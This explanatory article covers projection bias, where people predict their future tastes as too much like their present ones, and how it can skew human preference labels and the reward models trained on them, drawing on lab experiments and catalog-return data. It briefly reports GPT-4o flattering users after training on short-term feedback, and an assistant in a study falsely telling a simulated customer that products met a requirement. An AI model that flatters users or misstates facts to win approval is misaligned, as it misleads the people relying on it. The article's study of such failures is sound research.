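# Projection bias in human feedback and its effect on reward models

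## Projection bias and how reward models learn from judgments

Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more closely than they will. Economists and psychologists have studied it in shoppers, patients and diners, among others. It matters for AI because developers train many AI systems on human judgments, and a person's condition may change between giving a judgment and living with its result.

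Suppose a user has just finished a large lunch and asks an AI assistant to plan dinner for tomorrow evening. The assistant offers plan A, a beef stew with bread, and plan B, a salad and some fruit. The user knows she will come home hungry tomorrow, but because she is full now, the stew appeals to her less than it will then, and she may well click on plan B. The company that runs the assistant stores the click without recording her appetite and uses it, with many thousands of others, to train the next version.

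### Tastes that depend on a state

Economists describe tastes with a utility function, which assigns a number to how good an experience is for a person. Here we write it as u(c, s), where c is what the person consumes and s is her state, meaning whatever sets her tastes at that moment. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2003) uses both terms broadly. Consumption covers any experience that affects current well-being, including owning an object or living on dialysis. The state covers the effects of past behaviour, such as an addiction, and outside influences such as mood or peer pressure. Hunger, fatigue, habit and health are all states.

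Now let a person in present state s′ predict how much she will enjoy c at a later time, when her state will be s. An accurate forecaster would answer u(c, s). Write ũ(c, s | s′) for the answer she in fact gives. Loewenstein and colleagues define simple projection bias as

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

for some α between 0 and 1. The prediction is a weighted average of her true future taste and her present taste, and α is the weight on the present. At α = 0 she predicts correctly. At α = 1 she assumes that her tastes will not change at all. Anywhere in between she gets the direction of the change right and its size wrong, as office workers did when Read and van Leeuwen asked them, hungry or full, to pick a snack for the following week.

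The formula assumes that the user correctly foresees her state (she knows she will be hungry) but misjudges how hunger will change her tastes. Loewenstein and colleagues note that it would make little difference to assume instead that she understands the effect of hunger but underestimates how hungry she will get. They also assume that she does not notice the error while making it. A shopper can know that she tends to overbuy when hungry and still do so on a particular trip.

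The inventors of simple projection bias point out two limits of the model. It uses one α for every kind of state, so it implies that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction. It also doesn't let α vary with the present state, so it can't describe a person who forecasts well when full and badly when hungry. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) allow a separate α for each kind of state, and then offer a looser definition that requires only that predictions lie between true future tastes and present ones. Describing raters who are variously tired, anxious and hungry would presumably require the richer version. The single α is still the easiest way to see what the error does to training data.

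### From a preference label to a reward

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers collect human evaluations of a model's outputs, fit a second model to imitate those evaluations, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The second model is called the reward model, and the first, which responds to users, is called the policy.

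Most of the evaluations are preference labels, each recording which of two outputs a person preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main sources. Paid annotators, usually hired through a data vendor, compare responses under detailed written instructions. Users of a finished product sometimes choose between two responses shown side by side, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single response. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the company's April 2025 update of GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

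To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how preferences produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a hidden reward r and sets the chance that a rater picks output A over output B at

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts a reward gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 into 0.73 and a gap of 2 into 0.88. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

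The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. For each label, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the training loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Suppose raters pick A over B in 69 of 100 comparisons. The score gap that best fits those labels is 0.8, because σ(0.8) is 0.69. A reward model with enough capacity and data will learn a gap close to 0.8, regardless of why raters chose B in the other 31 comparisons.

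In the last step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy so as to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy under training, π_ref is the model it started from, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they assign to responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized against it without limit ends up producing responses that score well but serve people badly.

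The standard reward function r(x, y) has no term for the rater's state, s. Casper and colleagues note that the standard set-up assumes a human whose desires fit a single reward function, with random noise on top. Lambert makes the same point from the history of the field, observing that reinforcement learning developed on problems where a given action in a given situation earns a fixed reward, while human preferences drift with experience. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose writing the reward as r(x, y | s). Each label then follows a Bradley–Terry formula for the rater's state at that moment, and the reward model fits an average over the states that occur in the data. They focus on stress among annotators and offer a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, but they do not report a measured effect. Projection bias requires two states, because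 the label depends on both the state in which the rater judges and the state in which she expects the result to arrive. The quantity inside σ should therefore be the predicted utility ũ(c, s | s′).

RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to shape a language model after its initial training. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of sample answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. AI models now supply part of the preference data, but Lambert says leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Projection bias can enter directly only through the human labels, which mostly concern style and preferences that are hard to check automatically.

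### The meal plans in numbers

If utility is measured in the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in utility between two plans determines the probability of choosing each. Plan A's utility is 2 higher than plan B's when the user is hungry and 1 lower when she is full. She will be hungry tomorrow evening, so the true gap is 2, and a rater without projection bias would choose A with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

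Give her an α of 0.4, an illustrative value, and let her judge straight after lunch. Her predicted gap is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8,

and her chance of choosing A falls to σ(0.8) = 0.69. The better plan still wins most of the time. But votes for the worse plan have gone from 12 in a hundred to 31, and a reward model that fits labels like hers will learn a gap of 0.8, less than half the true one.

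The outcome is worse when A's true advantage is smaller. Suppose A beats B by only 0.5 when she is hungry and still loses by 1 when she is full. The predicted gap is now 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1. Her chance of choosing A drops from 0.62 to about 0.48, so most labels favour the dinner she will enjoy less. The sign flips whenever the true advantage is smaller than α/(1 − α) times the present disadvantage. For α = 0.4 and a disadvantage of 1, this means any true advantage below 0.67. Collecting more labels from people who have just eaten would only estimate the wrong gap more precisely, though a pool that mixes full and hungry raters behaves differently.

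Policy optimisation can turn the small shift from 0.62 to 0.48 into a large one. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). If the two plans start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a reward model with the true gap of 0.5 would lead the assistant to suggest plan A about 99% of the time. With the learned gap of −0.1, it would do so about 27% of the time.

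The error can go in either direction. If the user is hungry when she rates but will eat the meal just after a large lunch, when A is worse by 1, she predicts a gap of 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 and leans towards the stew. If she is hungry both when she rates and when she eats, the two gaps in the formula are the same, so her prediction is right whatever her α. Projection bias causes an error only when her state changes between rating and eating and her tastes change with it.

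### Errors that look similar

Several other mistakes can produce a label for the wrong dinner, and they call for different remedies.

Present bias gives extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now. A user with present bias might choose the salad because the stew would mean going to the shop tonight, even though she accurately predicts that she will wish she had gone. If neither dinner required shopping tonight, present bias would give her no reason to prefer either plan, since both dinners fall tomorrow, but projection bias would still favor the salad because she is full now. Loewenstein and colleagues also contrast projection bias with hyperbolic discounting, the usual formal model of present bias. In that model, a person's real preferences conflict over time, and she can know this and take precautions. Under projection bias, her real preferences are consistent, but she mispredicts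 them.

Projection bias is harder to separate from impact bias, which means overestimating how strongly or how long one will react to an event. In a study by Gilbert and others, described in the working paper by Loewenstein and colleagues, assistant professors at the University of Texas were fairly accurate about how winning or losing tenure would feel at first, but expected the feeling to last longer than earlier candidates reported. Projection bias can cause this pattern, because getting used to a new situation is itself a change of state, and people underestimate how far it will go. The two biases still differ, because impact bias is always an overestimate, while projection bias pulls a forecast towards present taste and so can make it too high or too low. The full diner, for example, underestimates how much she will enjoy tomorrow's stew.

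False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many other people think, feel or behave as one does. A lifelong vegetarian who supposes that most diners would pick the salad makes this mistake, which doesn't involve predicting a future state. In the working paper, Loewenstein and colleagues group false consensus with the curse of knowledge, the tendency to think that others know what one knows. In each case, as in projection bias, the judgment falls between the truth and a naive starting point. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people may start from their own present view and adjust too little, but leave open whether one mechanism causes all of these errors.

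Lastly, a rater may be wrong about the facts. She picks the stew because the assistant told her that it takes twenty minutes, when it takes three hours. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study errors of this kind with simulated shoppers. An assistant they trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two products met a requirement for 8K screen resolution. In their definitions, the evaluator's preferences stay fixed and the error is in her belief about the world. Telling the diner the real cooking time would correct her belief, but she would still be full. Factual errors and projection can also overlap. A user who forgets that she has no time for lunch tomorrow holds a false belief about her own future state, and her label may look just like one that comes from projection.

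### Three kinds of rating

How much of this can affect a given label depends on what the rater is judging.

In the simplest case, the annotator judges how good a text is now, for example by reading two summaries of an article and picking the clearer one. She has no later taste to forecast, so α has no effect. Her state can still matter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, instructions and interface design among the things that alter human judgments, and warns that annotators' labels drift over time. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, define a "human feedback state", which can include the rater's knowledge and exhaustion, and observe that current RLHF methods often leave such context out. If an annotator prefers the shorter summary because she is tired, her label depends on her state, but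 it is not evidence of projection bias because she has not mispredicted anything.

Ratings that involve no prediction are probably less common than they look. Developers often ask raters which response is more helpful, and Liang and colleagues point out that helpfulness frequently depends on what happens after someone acts on the text, rather than on the text itself. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that people assess unfinished sequences of behaviour by mentally extending them to a likely outcome. So a rating that seems to concern only the text can also include a prediction. Lambert uses the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day and could receive either a blunt reply or a warm one. If she picks the reply that feels better tonight, she is reporting a present taste, but if she picks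 the one she thinks will have served her better by tomorrow, she is predicting while in a panic what she will prefer once she is calmer.

Projection bias affects the label directly when a rater judges advice whose result she will experience later, in a different state, and the value of that result depends on her state. Examples include the meal plans, an exercise programme chosen in a burst of energy, and a summer holiday booked in winter, which Loewenstein and colleagues expect to be somewhere too hot. The bias doesn't arise when a user asks which of two train tickets is cheaper, because the answer doesn't depend on her state. The typical rater in this position is a user of a deployed assistant, who can press a thumbs-up button as soon as the answer appears, long before she has followed it. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, which circulated as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI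 conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The problem in that case was that the model flattered its users, which is not evidence of projection bias, but users gave those ratings at the same early stage.

Paid annotators are mostly in a third position, since they judge on behalf of someone else. An annotator who compares two dinner plans for a stranger will eat neither, so her own future tastes don't matter. Her present state can still distort her guess about what the stranger will want, an error known as interpersonal projection bias. The clearest example that Loewenstein and colleagues report is a coffee-mug experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein. People who owned a mug asked $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one offered $1.85. The experimenters then paid each group for accurate guesses of the other's price. Owners guessed that buyers would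 pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both groups adjusted from their own price in the right direction, but only about halfway. In the projection formula, with the other person's state as s and one's own as s′, these guesses correspond to an α of 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. Average prices for mugs can't support a general estimate, but they make the 0.4 in the meal-plan example look less arbitrary. Follow-up experiments, according to the working paper, indicate that the error about others comes from an error about oneself: people misjudge the price they would name in the other role.

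An annotator who has just eaten lunch and compares dinner plans for a hungry stranger can therefore skew the label in the same way as the diner. She may also know less than the diner, because the prompt may not mention that the stranger will be hungry. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. Separating the two roles might reduce flattery in the trained model while making long conversations impractical to label. It would do little to reduce projection bias, because the prompt writer projects onto her later self and the outside annotator projects onto a stranger, though the prompt writer does know her own plans.

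## Laboratory experiments that change a person's state

To measure projection bias, an experimenter has to ask people in different states to judge the same future outcome, and also find out what people choose when they are already in the state that will apply. Hunger works well because it comes and goes within a day. Experimenters have also used ownership, craving and fatigue. Fatigue is the most relevant to people who label data for a living.

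### Snacks for next week

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered employees of banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week's time. They could choose fruit (an apple or a banana) or junk food (crisps, coated nuts, a Mars bar or a Snickers bar). The researchers made some of the offers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and told each person at which of these two times the snack would arrive. This gave four groups of 50 people, none of whom knew they were in an experiment. The shares who chose junk food were as follows.

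| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while full | 56% | 26% |

People took the future into account, since expecting to be hungry raised the share by 30 points among those who were full and by 36 among those who were hungry. But present hunger also raised it, by 16 to 22 points, although it didn't affect their appetite a week later.

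The table gives a rough estimate of α. If people who chose while hungry were right about an afternoon snack, the correct share is 78%, and people who chose while full fell 22 points short of it. The two groups whose state did not change are 52 points apart, so α is 22/52, or 0.42. If people who chose while full were right about a snack after lunch, the correct share is 26%. People who chose while hungry exceeded it by 16 points, so α is 16/52, or 0.31.

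The formula for α uses utilities, while these figures are shares of people, but this matters little. Converting the shares into utility gaps with the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model gives 0.44 and 0.31. It matters more that the calculation assumes the unchanged groups are correct and attributes the whole difference between one o'clock and five o'clock to hunger, when employees may also be tired at five. The estimates are also imprecise, since each share has a standard error of six or seven points. In two of the groups, the head counts in a table in the paper differ by one person from those implied by the shares above. Using the table's counts changes the two values to 0.46 and 0.35.

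A week later the researchers came back and let everyone choose again, this time for immediate consumption. The share choosing junk food rose in every group. Among people who were full on both occasions, it rose from 26% to about 70%. Projection bias can't explain this increase, because their state was the same both times. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to present bias, so they measure the effect of hunger only by comparing advance choices with each other.

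### Mugs and craving

People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, tested whether people predict this change. They showed a university mug to several classes and asked about half the students to imagine owning it and mark the prices at which they would give it up. Then they gave everyone a mug and a real chance to sell it. At Carnegie Mellon University, the 14 students who made a forecast predicted an average price of $3.73 but wanted $5.40 once they had the mug. Another 13 who had made no forecast wanted $6.46. Adults in evening classes at the University of Pittsburgh also predicted too low a price, $3.27, and then wanted $4.56.

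Nobody in those classes had a reason to forecast carefully, so Loewenstein and Adler ran a version with real consequences on 106 executive students at Northwestern University. Half had to commit to a selling price before a coin toss decided whether they would get a mug, and they asked for $4.16 on average. Students who already had a mug asked for $5.96, while students without one valued it at $4.05. The forecasts therefore covered 11 cents of the $1.91 gap, which corresponds to an α of 0.94. After the toss, 17 of the 34 winners wished they had asked for more, and three wished they had asked for less.

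Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, had students guess other people's prices instead of their own. In their first experiment, with 61 Cornell undergraduates, owners wanted $5.40 and buyers offered $1.56. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.06, which gives α values of 0.36 and 0.35. In a repeat of the experiment with 43 students, owners asked $6.37.

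The α values of 0.94 and 0.35 do not show that people forecast themselves worse than they forecast strangers. Loewenstein and Adler asked students without a mug to choose between the mug and a sum of money, whereas Van Boven and colleagues asked such students to pay out of their own pockets, which lowered their prices and doubled the gap between their prices and owners' prices. The errors about owners' prices were similar in dollars, at $1.80 in the Northwestern experiment and $1.34 and $1.98 in the Cornell ones. Because α is the error divided by the gap, it can differ a good deal even when the errors are similar.

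At Cornell, neither paying students for accuracy nor prior knowledge of the endowment effect did much to reduce the bias. Van Boven and colleagues offered half of the 43 students $2 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, and those students did not guess significantly better. Of the 61 students, 28 had studied the endowment effect in class, with a mug experiment almost identical in design to the example, and they showed the bias as strongly as the rest. These groups were small enough to hide a modest improvement. Owning a mug did make a difference. In a later experiment, 54 students acted as agents who had to buy a mug from an owner, and the researchers gave some of them a mug of their own beforehand. Those agents offered $6.24 on average, and the others offered $5.36. The agents with mugs also named higher prices when they imagined being the seller, although their explicit guesses about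 the actual owner's price were close to those of the other agents.

Later work complicates the mug results. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, documents a general tendency to overestimate what other people will pay, and argues that it contributes to the gap between owners and buyers. An owner who overestimates what buyers will pay may be making this general mistake rather than projecting. Kurt and Inman (2013), in *Mispredicting Others' Valuations*, found that owners also underestimated what other owners would ask, and that buyers overestimated what other buyers would pay by more than 20%. A difference in state can't have caused these errors, because people were judging others in the same state as themselves. Van Boven and colleagues did not ask owners about other owners or buyers about other buyers, a comparison that experiments on interpersonal projection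 need, so their α values may include some of this general misjudgment.

The evidence on craving is more dramatic but much more limited. Badger, Loewenstein and others worked for eight weeks with 13 people being treated for heroin addiction with the substitute buprenorphine. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the procedure. Participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 just after a dose, and $60 just before one, while craving. Both valuations concerned the same future day and the same future craving. When craving participants could have the extra dose immediately, its median value was $75. Like the second round of snack choices, the increase from $60 to $75 reflects a difference in timing with no change of state.

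### Transcribing and counting

In Augenblick and Rabin's (2019) *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 participants chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They signed up for 4 to 12% fewer tasks when asked right after a bout of work than when asked before it. Their tiredness affected even their commitments for later dates, when it would have passed.

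The same experiment also measures present bias separately. Participants chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was scheduled for any later date. Projection bias and present bias were therefore roughly the same size here, and anyone who looked only at how much work people agreed to do could easily confuse them. Augenblick and Rabin estimate an α between 0.27 and 0.53. This range is compatible with a shift of only a few per cent in the number of tasks, because α compares the shift with the full effect of tiredness, which may itself be small. The estimate relies on strong assumptions about how the burden of effort grows, and the design separates projection bias from present bias only imperfectly.

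Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a related transcription experiment online over three days. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, which confirmed the present bias. The study did not estimate projection bias, and the order of its questions may have hidden it. Participants chose how much to work before doing the day's tasks, but predicted their later choices after finishing them. If tiredness lowered the predictions, participants would appear more aware of their present bias than they were.

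Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) ran the experiment closest to a paid annotator's situation, reported in *Failures in Forecasting*. They recruited 1,566 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The task was to count how often a given symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters, which took about 75 seconds per grid.

Some of these people, the workers, counted either 5 or 20 grids and then stated the most extra grids they would count for a fixed bonus. The experimenters then drew a random number, and any worker whose stated limit was above it had to count the drawn number of grids to earn the bonus, which gave workers a reason to answer honestly. Fresh workers, who had counted 5 grids, were willing to count 10.64 more per dollar, while tired workers, who had counted 20, were willing to count 6.81. The bonus was $2 for fresh workers and $3 for tired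 ones, which could explain part of the difference if each extra grid is more tiresome than the last. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch calculate that under one plausible cost function the larger bonus alone would have lowered the figure to 8.70, so tiredness must account for some of the drop.

That check is necessary because an experiment can measure projection only if the state really alters tastes. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch mention a study of gym attendance by Acland and Levy in which, according to a later comment by März, the change in tastes disappears under the appropriate estimation technique.

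Other participants, the predictors, guessed how much the average worker would be willing to do and earned 50 cents for each guess within five grids of the truth. They also counted 20 grids themselves, and the experimenters collected their guesses after 5 grids, after 20, or at both points.

Predictors in the same state as the workers guessed accurately. Fresh predictors guessed 10.81 for fresh workers, and tired predictors guessed 6.65 for tired ones. So on this task, people didn't show the general tendency to misjudge others that Kurt and Inman found with mugs. But fresh predictors guessed an average of 10.22 for tired workers, which was about 50% too high. Projection could produce that error, but so could ignorance, since someone who has counted 5 grids doesn't yet know how it feels to have counted 20.

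This explanation does not apply to tired predictors, who had been fresh about 15 minutes earlier. The experimenters had stopped them at that point and reminded them that they would later have to guess about people in the same position. Even so, the 222 predictors who made their first guess after 20 grids estimated 8.44 for fresh workers, which is 21% too low.

Another 223 predictors guessed about fresh workers twice, once after doing 5 grids themselves and again after 20. Their first guesses were about right. After the extra 15 grids, they lowered their guesses by 19% on average, and the number accurate enough to earn the bonus fell by about a quarter. They had learned nothing new about how a person feels after 5 grids, so a lack of information can't explain why their guesses got worse. If tiredness distorts guesses by the same percentage in both directions, projection accounts for about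 1.4 of the 3.4 grids per dollar by which fresh predictors overestimated tired workers, and unfamiliarity with the task accounts for the other 2.

One group of 221 tired predictors, however, did not underestimate fresh workers, guessing 11.24. They had earlier made a very high guess about tired workers, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that they anchored on it. With that group included, the effect of tiredness on guesses about fresh workers shrinks to 1.36 grids per dollar and is barely significant (p = 0.049). Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also accept that a version of the curse of knowledge could explain part of the result. Predictors may have discovered during the extra work that counting was worse than it first seemed, and then assumed that fresh workers already knew this.

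Individual guesses were also very noisy. They missed by 10 to 15 grids on average, when the true answers were about 20. Among tired predictors, sharing the workers' state improved accuracy by only 0.73 of a grid. A developer who inspected single judgments would probably never notice a distortion of that size, and collecting more labels from tired people would not remove it. Asking raters how sure they are might not help either. In an unplanned analysis by Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, predictors who at some point called themselves "extremely confident" changed their first guesses by 26.7% once they were tired, while the others changed theirs by 14.6%.

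Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also asked 298 fresh workers to predict their own limit after 20 grids. They predicted 22.11 grids on average but later agreed to 17.02, an overestimate of 30%. The error about tired strangers was 50%, which suggests that people project more onto others than onto their future selves. This comparison is weak because both figures include ignorance of the task. If people know their own stamina better than a stranger's, ignorance accounts for a smaller part of the 30%. If it accounts for none, self-projection is slightly stronger than the 21% error that tired predictors made about others.

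The 30% figure also depends heavily on the comparison group. Tired workers who had made no forecast were willing to do 20.44 grids for the same bonus, and the fresh workers' predictions were only 8% above that. It isn't clear why people who had made a forecast later agreed to less work. The 21% error and the 19% revision are better evidence because they come from people who had experienced both states.

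### Does the direction matter?

George Loewenstein's early work on what he called empathy gaps focused on calm people who underestimate how being aroused would affect them. Read and van Leeuwen describe one such experiment, in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before attempting the questions took the chocolate much more often than those who had already tried them and become curious. These experiments test only the predictions that calm people make about being aroused. Their errors might be larger than those of aroused people predicting a calm state, because people seldom think about arousal when they don't feel it. They might equally be smaller, because aroused people concentrate on the present.

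The table roughly compares the experiments that tested both directions. For each, it gives the error as a share of the true gap between the two states, the same simple α as in the snack calculation.

| Experiment | Predicting hunger, ownership or tiredness from outside it | Predicting its absence from inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and van Leeuwen, snacks | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Van Boven and colleagues, 61 students | 0.35 | 0.36 |
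| Van Boven and colleagues, 43 students | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, first guesses | 0.89 | 0.57 |

Only the counting experiment has a large asymmetry, and ignorance of the task inflates the higher figure. The difference in the snack experiment is well within sampling error. This gives little reason to think that calm raters are worse than aroused ones. It is safer to expect errors in both directions, with rested annotators overestimating what exhausted users will be willing to do and exhausted annotators underestimating what rested users will be willing to do.

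The values for counting are high partly because the two groups of workers had different bonuses, which makes the true gap hard to define. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch also estimate the bias from how closely each tired predictor's guesses follow her own willingness to work. This estimate is 0.23 if the burden of effort grows in proportion to the work and 0.41 if it grows with the square of the work. The experiment therefore supports estimates from about a quarter to more than a half, depending on the method.

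### Which choice counts as correct

When someone guesses how many grids another person will agree to count, the other person's answer shows whether the guess was right. The right answer is less clear in an experiment by Van Boven and Loewenstein, which Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch summarise. Participants read about three hikers lost in the woods and said whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant for the hikers. Those who had just exercised for at least 20 minutes were more likely to say thirst. Their state evidently affected their judgment, but since there were no hikers to ask, nobody can say whether exercise made their answers worse.

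A person's present state may sometimes improve a choice. *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, a partial replication of earlier work on thirst and choices for the next day, suggests that adults may use their present state to anticipate a similar situation tomorrow. Someone who expects to eat salty pretzels again has good reason to ask for water. Earlier research suggests otherwise, since adults who chose pretzels over water for the future tended to have better working memory and higher college grades.

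Treating the $35 answers as mistakes requires the value judgment that the $60 patients named while craving is the better guide to what the dose is worth to them. A patient who is trying to stay off heroin might say the $35 is closer to what it is worth. Read and van Leeuwen raise a similar point about snacks. Someone who orders fruit for next week may know that she will want chocolate, and choose fruit to impose self-control on her later self. In that case she has not mispredicted her tastes. If people do this more often when full than when hungry, part of the 0.31 and 0.42 is not projection.

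Apart from the doses of buprenorphine, the stakes in these experiments were a snack, a mug or pay for dull tasks, and the states lasted minutes or hours. It is unclear how far the results apply to slower changes, such as a new habit or a long illness. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch think projection may be weaker where tastes differ for reasons less visceral than fatigue. Loewenstein and Adler think the bias may extend to many slower changes, because people probably get less feedback about those than about owning things.

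## Purchases, returns and the weather

Economists can't make car buyers hungry or tired, but they can study how purchases vary with the weather, which also changes buyers' states. Someone shopping for a winter coat on a freezing afternoon is in a different state from someone shopping on a mild one, and neither chose the temperature. The coat will last for years, and one cold afternoon is almost no evidence of how cold those years will be. If the weather on the day of purchase still influences what people buy, they may be projecting. Coats sell better in December than in June anyway, so the useful comparison is between unusually cold and unusually warm days at the same place and time of year.

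### Why people buy too much

Loewenstein and colleagues derive what projection bias should do to purchases of durable goods. Suppose a coat will last D days and its value to the buyer varies at random from day to day around an average of μ̄. She pays a price P, and the coat arrives too late to wear on the day she orders it. Its true expected worth to her is

Dμ̄ − P,

which doesn't depend on how she feels today. If today's value is μ₁ and she has simple projection bias, she instead perceives

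Dμ̄ + αD(μ₁ − μ̄) − P.

The middle term is the error. It is positive when she values the coat more than usual and negative when she values it less.

Suppose a coat lasts 200 days and is worth $1.50 on each cold day and $0.50 on each mild one, with both kinds equally common. Its true worth is $200. With an α of 0.4, the buyer thinks it is worth $240 on a cold day and $160 on a mild one. If the shop charges $230, she shouldn't buy the coat, but on a cold day she does. If the shop charges $180, she should buy it, but on a mild day she doesn't. If she has only one day to buy, she has a 50% chance of making the wrong decision at either price.

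This changes when she has more chances to buy. If she passes the shop on five days with independent weather, she will buy the overpriced coat unless all five are mild, so she ends up with it 97% of the time. She misses the bargain only if all five days are mild, which happens 3% of the time. If she doesn't buy, she can still buy next week, but a purchase is hard to undo. Projection bias therefore leads to too many purchases on average, even though it lowers her valuation as often as it raises it.

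A preference label is more like a single shopping visit than repeated ones, because a rater usually judges a given pair of outputs once. The tendency to overbuy would matter more for an assistant that offers the same subscription every day until the user accepts.

If the buyer can wear the coat on the first day, today's weather should affect what they will pay, but only slightly. In the version that Bushong (2025) presents to students in *Behavioral Economics*, an extra dollar of value today adds one dollar to what an unbiased buyer will pay. For a buyer with projection bias, it adds 1 + α(T − 1) dollars, where T is the number of days the good lasts. With the 200-day coat and an α of 0.4, the biased buyer will pay about $81 more. Even an α of 0.01 would make the response about three times the unbiased one. Cold weather also tends to last more than a day, so today's weather is some guide to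 the days that follow. If the cold lasted ten days, an unbiased buyer might pay $10 more for each extra dollar of daily value, which is still far less than $81.

Loewenstein and colleagues point out that when tastes drift instead of fluctuating, projection bias leads people to buy too many things whose novelty wears off and too few that they would grow to like. A free trial can help sell the second kind. When a product's appeal fluctuates, sellers gain by getting people to buy while it is high, with enticing displays, cheerful music or one-click ordering.

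Overbuying alone is weak evidence for the bias, since other mistakes produce it too. In a study of three New England health clubs, which Loewenstein and colleagues discuss, DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members on a monthly contract paid $17 per visit and members on a yearly contract $15, although they could have paid $10 per visit without a contract. Members may have signed up while enthusiastic and assumed that the enthusiasm would last. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour another explanation, that members hoped a contract would commit them to exercise and overestimated their self-control. The price per visit can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show how members felt when they signed up.

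### Coats that go back

Higher coat sales on cold days would not prove projection bias either. On a cold morning, someone may notice that her old coat no longer keeps out the wind, or she may decide to place an order she had planned for next week. Both are sensible reasons to buy a coat that day, and neither gives her a reason to return it.

Suppose the buyer in the example orders the $230 coat on a cold day, when she thinks it is worth $240, and it arrives on a mild day, when she thinks it is worth $160. She will return it unless the trouble of doing so costs her more than $70. The $180 coat is a good purchase when ordered on a cold day, and she would return it only if it arrived on a mild day and the trouble cost her less than $20. If many buyers have projection bias, orders placed on unusually cold days should include more coats that weren't worth the price, and buyers should return more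 of the coats ordered on those days.

*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) tested this prediction on mail-order sales of cold-weather items. Items were 3.95% more likely to be returned when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. This is a relative increase, so a return rate of 15%, for instance, would rise to about 15.6%. The increase is small for such a large drop in temperature, but most returns presumably concern size, fit or colour, and the weather can only affect buyers who were nearly indifferent about the purchase.

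A small change in returns can therefore occur even when α is substantial. Conlin and colleagues also fitted a structural model, a set of equations for when people order and return things, and their estimates of α were mostly between about a third and a half. The snack experiment in Amsterdam gave similar values. This agreement is encouraging, but estimating α from orders requires assumptions about how much more a coat is worth on a cold day and how much trouble a return causes, because order records don't include either.

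Returns are good evidence against the explanation that the cold showed buyers they needed a coat, because those buyers should be at least as likely to keep it. They are also good evidence against the explanation that the cold only changes when people buy, because someone who orders in November instead of December still wants the coat when it comes. They are less conclusive about whether the cold changes who orders. A cold day might bring in casual shoppers who send back more of everything, and one check would be whether these customers also return more goods unrelated to the cold.

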